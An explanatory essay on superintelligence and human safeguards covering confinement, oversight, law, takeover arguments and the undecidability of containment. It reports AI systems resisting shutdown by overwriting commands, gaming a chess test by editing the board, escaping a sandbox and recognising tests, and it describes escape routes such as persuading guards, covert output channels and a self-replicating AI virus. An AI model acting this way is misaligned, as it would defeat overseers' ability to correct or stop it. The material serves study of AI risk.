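# Superintelligent AI and the limits of human safeguards: confinement, oversight, law and international agreement

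## What superintelligence, safeguards and oversight mean

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all domains that matter. None exists as of December 2026, though some companies have made building one their stated goal. Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded a firm called Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta set up a division named Meta Superintelligence Labs a year later. To keep very capable AI from causing harm, people run it on isolated computers, monitor what it does, write safety policies for the companies that build it, restrict who may use it, pass laws and negotiate agreements between states. People have long asked whether such safeguards would hold against a system more intelligent than the people overseeing it. A related question is whether those people would follow their own rules.

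The standard definition of superintelligence comes from *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he names include social skills and wisdom as well as creativity in science. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) similarly requires it to outperform people by a wide margin in "virtually all domains of interest". Because social skills count, a system that could prove any theorem but could not tell when someone was lying to it would not qualify. Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and do badly at many things a single brain does easily, such as holding a conversation in real time. The definition therefore compares a superintelligence with the best individual humans. How much power its greater ability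 would give it over the organisations it would actually face, such as a laboratory with thousands of staff or a government, is a separate dispute.

A system can be superhuman in one domain without being superintelligent. Chess programs have beaten world champions since the 1990s and can do nothing else. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, call such systems narrow AI and contrast them with general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. They reserve "artificial general intelligence" for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is well beyond that. But a system that is superhuman in only a few domains can still defeat a safeguard if those domains include the skills needed to get past it. The obvious example is finding flaws in software, since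 the barriers that confine an AI are mostly software.

### From Turing to Bostrom

In 1951, when electronic computers were still new, the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine might think better than people do. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him as saying that even if people could keep the machine subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species.

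The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was more hopeful. He began by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good therefore expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, which works only if it is already safe enough to ask.

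Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and did not believe that anyone could contain it. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such systems physically or with built-in rules and using their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a master who takes one minute to reply gives the prisoner almost two years to think. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. This prisoner has only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-grade mind run fast. Strong superhumanity would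 differ in kind, as a human mind differs from a dog's, and he doubted that a sped-up dog's mind would gain any human insight even after a thousand years of experience.

Vinge also objected that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a device clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous model. This objection does not depend on how clever the device is. He thought competition would defeat legislation too, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

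Bostrom's 2014 book gave the subject much of its present vocabulary. *Superintelligence 13*, a study guide for an online reading group on the book, summarises how Bostrom divides the problem of control. A sponsor who pays people to build an AI needs them to do what the sponsor wants, which is the ordinary trouble of every employer. The developers then need the AI to do what they want, and that trouble is new. For the new one Bostrom considers two families of remedy: capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Capability control includes:

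- boxing, or cutting the AI's contact with the outside world to a minimum;
- incentives that make cooperation pay;
- stunting, or deliberately holding down its abilities or its information;
- tripwires, which are tests the AI does not know about, with a shutdown if it crosses a line.

In a commentary for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, John Danaher explained Bostrom's view that people would have to put either kind of remedy in place before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might have a decisive advantage over them and be impossible to constrain.

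### Safeguards, oversight and alignment

A safeguard is any technical, organisational or legal measure meant to stop an AI system or its users from causing serious harm. Software and treaties can both be safeguards. Confinement is a safeguard that limits what an AI can reach or influence, for example by running it in an isolated computer system called a sandbox. Oversight is a safeguard in which people, or AI systems that people trust, observe what an AI does and can correct or stop it.

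Oversight requires both observing a system and being able to stop it. In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, Brian Clegg returned to Turing's idea of pulling the plug and wondered whether Bostrom had thought about it enough, including shutting down the power station if necessary. That might work, but someone would have to recognize when it was needed and be willing to black out a city.

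*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) analyses control using ideas from engineering and management theory. A working control loop senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal. Clegg's plug is only a means of intervening, without the sensing or deciding. The controller also needs what the paper calls requisite variety, meaning enough force, speed and reach to deal with whatever gets in the way. When the system being controlled is an AI, much of the shortfall in requisite variety comes from the capability gap, the difference in ability between the system and its supervisor. Scalable oversight refers to methods by which a weaker supervisor, human or AI, tries to judge the work of a stronger system.

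Researchers disagree somewhat about what losing control means. Bengio and colleagues mean that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Chin and colleagues think most such definitions are incomplete. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people lose control when they can no longer secure what they care about, such as a steady food supply, whether or not an AI has taken charge. On that view, AI far below superintelligence can already cause people to lose some control. This is a fair reason not to treat superintelligence as the point where trouble begins. But a particular safeguard is easier to judge by the narrower question of whether people can still see what the system is doing and correct or stop it.

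Alignment, by contrast, means giving an AI the right aims in the first place, so that it uses its abilities in line with human intentions or values. It is roughly what Bostrom called motivation selection. Safeguards are for cases where alignment has failed, or where nobody can tell whether it has succeeded. Some methods belong to both categories. For example, training a chatbot to refuse requests for weapon recipes shapes its behaviour from the inside, but it also works as a safeguard. Safeguards would be needed even if alignment were perfect, because the intentions an AI is aligned with may be those of a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and an AI perfectly aligned with a poisoner would endanger everyone else.

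### Two ways to fail

A safeguard can fail because the AI outsmarts it. The system can find a hole in its sandbox, as some OpenAI agents did in 2026, give its supervisor a report with errors the supervisor cannot spot, or recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Bengio and colleagues found that by February 2026 it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

A safeguard can also fail because people evade, remove or neglect it, even when the AI is not very capable. A user might word a request so that a filter misses it, a company might switch off a monitor that slows its product down, or a state might sign a treaty and keep building in secret. According to *Superintelligence 13*, boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly buy time, because a less careful developer's AI can overtake one under such limits. A political scientist commenting on the guide objected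 to how often other participants wrote "we" and "our". Politics always includes a "them", the commenter argued, such as rival states and competing security agencies within a single state, some more careful than others.

Each kind of failure makes the other more likely. Tighter confinement makes an AI less useful, so people have more to gain by dropping it. When people neglect safeguards, an AI needs less ability to escape. A persuasive AI might also outsmart a guard, who then removes the safeguard on its behalf.

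A malicious actor is a person, group or state that wants to use AI to cause harm. For example, an extortionist might get a model to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, by telling it that the code is for a class on computer security. Tricking a model past its safeguards in this way is called jailbreaking. A careless actor is a developer, user or state that intends no harm but skips, weakens or ignores safeguards. One example involves an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A developer who is behind schedule might test a new agent on a machine with live internet access because the isolated test machine is busy until Monday. A sensible default setting or the threat of a fine might have stopped the developer, but would be less likely to deter the extortionist, who already accepts the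 risk of prison. A state can be careless with its own AI and also use AI maliciously against a rival.

The safeguards themselves can be put in order, starting at the machine and moving outward:

1. Confinement.
2. Supervision of the AI's work, by people or by other AI systems.
3. Company policy, in which a developer commits itself to particular precautions once its models reach a given level of danger. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, by the count of Bengio and colleagues, and most of these efforts remain voluntary.
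4. Restricted access, which keeps dangerous abilities away from people likely to misuse them. A developer gives up most of this safeguard by releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it.
5. National law, which binds developers whether they like it or not. Lawmakers need some measurable sign of which models to regulate, and one candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model (10^26, say).
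6. International agreement. States have no police force above them, so a great deal depends on verification: checking that a party is doing what it promised.

From confinement to oversight, law and international agreement, safeguards depend less and less on whether the AI can outwit them and more on how people behave. An AI cannot hack a treaty, but it might help a signatory violate one.

### What AI can do in December 2026

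Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are superhuman in parts of mathematics and very strong at programming. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Agents can also work on a task for a long time.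 Anthropic reported that a team of them wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks. In February Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents reliably finished some programming tasks of about half an hour, but models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

None of this amounts to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which also requires wisdom and social skill. The Riemann proof took months of work under expert guidance, although most of the several hundred mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each, according to press coverage that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. For oversight, the form of the Riemann proof may matter more than its subject. Alpöge published no version for human readers because written versions ran to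 more than 250,000 pages. Torres notes that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain how. Mathematicians can accept this proof without understanding it because experts vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis and several independent programs checked the steps. A supervisor judging whether an AI's plan is safe seldom has an exact definition of "safe" to check it against.

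## Why greater ability might, or might not, give an AI power over people

The fear that a superintelligence would take power from people rests on a chain of claims, and sceptics reject different links in it. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. AI ability does not stop at the human level.
2. Once an AI matches people, its operators can run many copies of it, each working far faster than a person.
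3. AI can speed up AI research, so the gap grows quickly.
4. An AI with the wrong aims has reason to resist correction.
5. A large enough advantage defeats human resistance.

The most pessimistic version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has worked on the problem for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), defends several of the same premises but calls the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable".

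### Whether ability stops at the human level

MIRI sees no reason why intelligence should be limited to the level of the human brain. The brain had to be small enough to pass through the birth canal, and data centres have no similar constraint. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. One program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player in three days without seeing a human game.

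Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AI's success at it is a poor guide to how AI will do in politics or in matters that require wisdom. The mathematics of 2026 is better evidence, because AI solved some problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but a proof also has a definite test of success. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. AI has passed the human level in some domains, but we don't yet know whether it will do so in those where success is harder to judge.

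Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence is not a single dimension. Russell replies that a chimpanzee probably has better short-term memory than a person. By Kelly's reasoning, people are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. This answers Kelly, but it also supports part of his argument, because people dominate chimpanzees through particular abilities, such as language and planning, and not through a higher total score. A supervisor would therefore learn more from a list of what a system can do than from its score on a general scale.

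Other sceptics doubt that superhuman AI is possible at all. Russell quotes a report from AI100, a long-running study of the field, which described a race of superhuman robots as probably impossible. He points out that the report gave no argument, and asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain. The premise that superhuman AI is possible has the best support of the five.

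### Copies, speed and AI research

A company that has trained a model can use the same computers to run many copies of it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects millions of copies in *The Adolescence of Technology*, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. MIRI goes much further and describes, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed and so do about two hundred years of thinking in a week.

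MIRI's figure relies on the switching speed of transistors, but a large model thinks much more slowly than its transistors switch because it carries out an enormous number of operations for every word it produces. Amodei's range is closer to the speed of present systems, though it too is partly a projection. Even at the low end of that range, a supervisor returning from a one-hour meeting would find that each copy had done more than a day's work.

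Both accept that thinking faster does not mean getting things done equally fast. Amodei notes that the physical world, or slow software, may slow the copies down. MIRI gives the example of a car that goes a hundred times faster, which would not make buying groceries a hundred times faster because of traffic and the queue at the till. But MIRI thinks a fast mind could avoid much of this delay. Designers of space probes cannot afford many launches, so they plan carefully and run cheap simulations first. An AI that thinks so fast that every experiment is slow by comparison could always work that way. It could also favour very small machines or microbes, which build and test things faster than large equipment does.

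The third premise, Good's intelligence explosion, is that machines would design better machines. Its two main difficulties concern skill and time.

Kapoor and colleagues tested agents' research skill directly. In a project called CRUX, they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This is better evidence than a benchmark score, because research mostly consists of choosing what to try and recognising whether it worked. But the result may not last. Kapoor and colleagues call it a first result and plan to repeat the test with improved models. A feedback loop also doesn't require agents that can write a good paper alone, since agents that make human researchers much faster would speed up AI research too, though less dramatically.

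*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that an intelligence explosion would happen "in slow motion" because major experimental breakthroughs take months to years. The paper makes an exception for digital domains, where tests are quick. AI research is largely digital, so the exception covers much of the most important case, although training a frontier model still occupies a great many chips for a long time.

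A slow intelligence explosion would weaken the argument without refuting it. A reader commenting on *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong thought that three years of working with near-human systems, before anything was obviously superintelligent, would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. The number is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is sound, since people could test their safeguards on systems too weak to defeat them. MIRI answers that many of the problems do not appear in weaker systems, so developers would still have to get a good deal right the first time.

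### Whether an AI would resist correction

An AI carrying out a project that lasts months would need to notice obstacles and find ways around them, because plans go wrong over that time. MIRI illustrates this with Stockfish, a chess program that has no feelings about its opponent but changes its plan whenever the opponent blocks it. Being shut down or having its goal changed would make an AI less likely to achieve nearly any goal it started with. A system that is good at removing obstacles therefore has the same reason to deal with both as with any other obstacle. Money, computers and influence also help with most goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final aims would converge on the same intermediate ones.

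*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises a proof by Turner and colleagues that, in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to acquire and keep power. For example, suppose a machine can switch off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which keeps nine others open. If someone assigns values to the ten outcomes at random, switching off is the best choice only one time in ten. With ninety-nine other outcomes, that falls to one time in a hundred. But nobody gives a real system a random goal, and trained models are not optimal. The theorem explains why resistance to shutdown could arise without anyone intending it, but not how likely that is.

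Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then directed AI research at Facebook, denied that the danger would arise by itself, saying that AI systems will not have self-preservation instincts or jealousy "unless we build these emotions into them". The psychologist Steven Pinker accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that people want to dominate because they evolved to, and that machines have a different history. Russell accepts that nobody will build in a fear of death, but says this makes no difference, because "it’s hard to achieve objectives if you’re dead".

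Russell is right that an AI needs no survival instinct to have a reason to stay on, but other reasons can outweigh the one its objective supplies. An AI that translates a document and then stops gains almost nothing by surviving. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler objected that studies of superintelligence had typically pictured a single rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. Drexler proposed thinking instead of a wide range of AI services. That was a reasonable picture in 2019, but customers will pay for agents that work towards a goal for hours or days, so companies have since put much of their effort into building them, as MIRI expected.

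Developers could also try to build an AI that accepts correction even when correction interferes with its task, a property researchers call corrigibility. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, it is an open question whether a system capable enough to resist correction can have this property.

The premise also assumes that the aims are wrong to begin with. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a very intelligent system would have such aims. He argued that a program clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of goals people had set would surely understand that it was causing those people problems. Russell replies that it might understand this and carry on, because its objective does not include avoiding those problems. Similarly, making a self-driving car a better driver does not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality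 thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

The orthogonality thesis shows that a superintelligence could have bad aims, and MIRI thinks it very likely would. Engineers train a modern model by rewarding certain behaviour rather than writing its aims line by line, and training preserves whatever produces that behaviour. Natural selection similarly favoured humans who reproduced, and gave them a taste for sugar that served them well until junk food became available. A model could likewise learn an aim that matches its developers' wishes in training but departs from them later. MIRI also argues that good behaviour in tests cannot settle the matter, since a system waiting for an opportunity to pursue bad aims would behave well too. That is logically fair, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because MIRI counts misbehaviour in today's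 models as a warning and finds little reassurance in their good behaviour.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the old search for language in apes, describes two experimental examples of resistance. In one, agents playing chess against Stockfish occasionally edited the board in their own favour, especially when the researchers had told them they could not win by normal play. In the other, models received an instruction to shut down while working through maths problems, and some overwrote the shutdown command even when explicitly told not to.

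These are strange situations, and a model may simply be completing its assigned task by the most direct route. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 such studies, covering eight properties that an AI would need to escape control. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it was designed to measure, covered the whole property and would carry over to real use. They judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that the risk is low. Strategic deception had the broadest support. Evidence for self-preservation came from a few narrow experiments, and no study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to the real world. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so some of the verdicts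 are probably out of date. For example, the group leaned against the view that models are aware of their own situation, but Bengio and colleagues found that models have since become better at recognising tests.

According to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, even an AI with a motive to resist would have reason to attempt a world takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success. Safeguards can lower that chance. They do less about smaller acts of resistance, such as disabling a monitor, which need far less luck and do the system little harm if they fail.

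### Whether a large advantage is enough

Turing thought of controlling machines by turning off the power, and people have proposed it ever since. Russell answers that a superintelligent system will already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. He writes that people can't just switch it off, in the same way that they can't beat AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. MIRI expects a superintelligence to win for the same reason that a 21st-century army would defeat an 11th-century one.

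Neither comparison accounts for the resources a superintelligence would start with. In Go and chess the two sides start evenly matched, and the modern army already has its tanks. A newly trained superintelligence would have no army or legal rights, and it would run on hardware that people own and supply with electricity. If a chess program had to start without most of its pieces, an ordinary player could beat it. So the question is how a superintelligence could use its ability to gain control of things in the world.

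*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* argues that the imminent danger lies in how much control an AI has over critical infrastructure, not in how intelligent it is. Even an AI that could persuade people would have to get past institutional and technical chokepoints. A persuaded engineer at a power company, for example, may still need a colleague's approval to change the settings. But the paper acknowledges that its remedies cannot cover an agent that gets around the controls before anyone responds and acts as soon as it has access. MIRI is concerned with exactly this case, and expects a superintelligence to make itself indispensable or stay undetected until it can strike decisively.

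A broader objection is that society may change slowly even if AI improves quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the tendency of both optimists and pessimists to treat it as something like a separate species. With Bommasani, they now call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still think the slow pace at which people and organisations change will determine how fast it transforms society. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues say that people who expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles easily, including some of the industry's fiercest critics, are treating it as all-powerful.

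This is a convincing account of how an economy absorbs a useful invention, but it is less reassuring about an adversary. Clinical trials are slow because people want to avoid harming patients, and an AI or a terrorist making a toxin would not run any. Rules and professional norms slow down only those who follow them. Physical bottlenecks apply to everyone, and physics and mathematics set some limits on what any attacker can do, but those limits may still leave an attacker many options.

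AI might also gain power without a fight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. If a hospital's AI handled every prescription and rota, staff could switch it off but would not dare to. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone building AI at one of the large labs, who did not want AI to rule humanity permanently but saw no other option and preferred it to everyone dying. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Slow institutions would delay both a handover of this kind and any attempt to reverse it.

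### The "Control Inversion" argument

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, thinks people would lose control even if the fourth premise were false. In *Control Inversion* (2025) he argues that as AI becomes more capable and autonomous, it begins to absorb power rather than give it to its owners as a tool does. For meaningful human control, he says, people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

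Aguirre makes the familiar argument that controlling a superintelligence would be a contest against a faster and better strategist. He adds that competition between developers and the savings from delegating to machines would weaken the controls. His most original point is that people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned superintelligence. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's rate, so that the staff do ten weeks of work in each of the executive's working days. By the time the executive has read a report and replied, the decision is long past. The staff may be entirely loyal and the company may do very well, but the executive is no longer running it in any useful sense.

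Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, even if it were willing to follow them. In his analogy, an ant colony that had somehow got humans to obey it would struggle to ask for anything beyond its own concerns.

Chief executives use budgets, auditors and signing limits to manage companies they could never follow in detail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore argues that effective control does not require a person to approve every action. Bounded permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed responses can provide much of this control, provided they still constrain the system when conditions change. An executive slower than the employees could still cap their spending, but the cap would hold only if the auditors were fast and honest enough. For a superintelligence, most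 of the auditors would have to be other AI systems.

Aguirre allows that formally verified systems, built with extreme care and made more capable only gradually, might in theory keep a superintelligence under control. That would take a near-complete reversal of present priorities, so his claim that control is "essentially unattainable" is strongest when applied to the path companies are on now. The claim implies that whoever builds superintelligence first would not control it for long.

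### Whether skill at hacking or persuasion would be enough

An AI might not need to be better than people at everything to gain power over them. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype computer virus that researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere built around open-weight models. It breaks into a computer, runs its own model on that machine's graphics chips, and uses the model to work out how to infect the next one. Uuk and colleagues had found only two studies of whether AI can replicate by itself, with opposite results, and rated the evidence "speculative". The virus strengthens that evidence, and it did not involve superintelligence. Cancelling an account cannot stop such a program, because it runs on computers it has broken into.

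There is less evidence about persuasion. Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly plausible" as well, on the basis of few studies or narrow experiments. Changing a volunteer's opinion in a laboratory is also weak evidence that an AI could talk a guard into handing over a password. An AI that could do so would defeat any safeguard that depends on one person's judgement, but would be less effective where several people must agree independently.

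Superhuman skill in a single area, such as hacking, could cause a disaster as well as defeat a safeguard. Taking power and keeping it while governments fight back is much harder, and would probably also require long-term planning, secrecy and a way to act in the physical world. However, a malicious actor using an AI that is superhuman only in hacking could do the planning and physical work themselves. A government that waits for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense before acting would therefore be waiting too long.

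### How the forecasts have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions, including his own. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026, but it passed 50% a year before then.

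Professional researchers did no better on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI released its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and the computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. Across all the forecasts he scored, superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were a little too optimistic.

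Older forecasts erred in the opposite direction, predicting advances too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists two from 1965: Herbert Simon's claim that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Good's view that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. Because the site collects only failures, it cannot show how often forecasters fail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also includes successes, and found that one of five settled predictions had come true. One of the misses was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the loudest predictions it can find.

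The two records are more compatible than they seem, because recent forecasters underestimated progress in measured skills such as mathematics and programming, while the famous failed forecasts were mostly about machines replacing people altogether. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters expected. Kapoor and colleagues would predict this gap between AI's skills and its effects.

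The forecasting record supports the first premise about superintelligence, at least in domains where a computer or an expert can check the answer. It also weakens any argument that relies on expert consensus to show that some ability is decades away. It provides almost no evidence about the fourth and fifth premises, because a score on FrontierMath does not measure whether a system would resist correction or whether people could stop it. The record also does not show when superintelligence would arrive.

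Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. Nobody who spotted an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to act. Unlike the asteroid, superintelligence has no known arrival date, and people who tried to predict AI's progress in mathematics were wrong by almost three decades.

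## Whether a superintelligence could be confined

Confinement is appealing largely because it does not depend on what an AI wants. *Option control*, an essay on preventing AI takeover, argues that if no action available to an AI has a real chance of leading to takeover, its motives don't matter for that purpose. The difficulty is keeping the AI useful as well. Engineers could seal a computer inside a metal room that blocks radio signals, allow no cables or visitors, and be fairly sure that whatever ran inside would harm nobody, but they would also get no benefit from it, such as a cure for a disease. A reader of *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a proposal to run a superintelligence inside a layer of encryption, asked how anyone would know it had worked if no output came out.

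Developers would need to confine an AI even to test whether it is safe, and they would have to make the container secure before knowing how secure it needed to be. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, predicts that careful teams will test a powerful system before using it, but warns that the tests may be dangerous. A system of human-level intelligence or above might tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet or persuade its operators to do something unwise.

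One compromise is to limit how much information a confined AI can give out. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written on confinement since 2012, suggested allowing an AI to answer only yes or no. Such answers can still convey a lot of information, since twenty of them can pick out one possibility from about a million. They can also still be dangerous. If an engineer asks whether a bridge design will hold, a single false "yes" can kill people.

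Computer security has an older version of this problem. In 1973 Butler Lampson asked how a customer could let someone else's program process confidential data without leaking it to the program's owner. Even a program allowed to send its owner only a bill could hide information in the exact amount charged. Lampson advised closing such hidden channels where possible and otherwise making them as narrow as the work allowed. Schroeder de Witt (2026) points out in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that narrowing a channel limits harm only if the sender has no particular reason to send the most damaging information. Unlike ordinary software, a capable agent might have such a reason, and a single bit is enough to reveal, for example, whether a person has a certain diagnosis.

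### The proof that no checker can judge every program

Instead of narrowing a program's output, people could inspect the program beforehand and run it only if it is harmless. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved that no procedure can determine for every program whether it is harmless. The proof builds on Turing's halting problem, from the 1930s.

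A program halts if it eventually finishes, and it can be very hard to tell whether it will. For example, a short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that there is no such number, so anyone who could tell whether this program halts could settle the conjecture.

Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. If one existed, someone could use it to write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program halts when given its own text. The contrary program then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. Given its own text, the contrary program would halt if and only if it didn't halt. That is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

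Alfonseca and colleagues turn a question about harm into this question about halting:

1. Suppose someone has a checker, Harm(R, D), which always finishes and always answers correctly whether running program R on input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, runs a routine that certainly harms people, such as opening the floodgates of a dam.
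3. T cannot hurt anyone by itself, because it runs in isolation. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise harms nobody.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. It must answer "harmful" exactly when T halts on I.
5. The checker would then solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can, so the checker cannot exist.

If T is the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the checker has to settle the conjecture before it can determine whether the floodgates will open. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues add that being superintelligent is such a property, so no general procedure could reliably recognise a superintelligence.

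### What the theorem leaves open

The proof applies to any machine that can run any program and do at least one harmful thing, regardless of its intelligence, so it covers an ordinary laptop connected to a dam. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this. People run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety, and nobody expects a phone app to launch missiles. The researchers doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. They may be right, but their theorem gives no reason to treat the two cases differently.

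The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. Such a machine must eventually halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle one could run it to find out which. This is impractical, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

The theorem is about all programs at once, so it leaves room to verify particular ones. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before halting. When they wrote, about 40 machines were still in contention for the five-state record. An online collaboration settled the question in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, which the undecidability theorem for busy beavers does not forbid because it doesn't rule out solving any particular case. Still, understanding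 five-state machines took decades, which supports the paper's view that inspecting a superintelligence would be very hard. But nobody designed those machines to be understood, whereas engineers who want to verify a program usually write it so that a proof will be possible.

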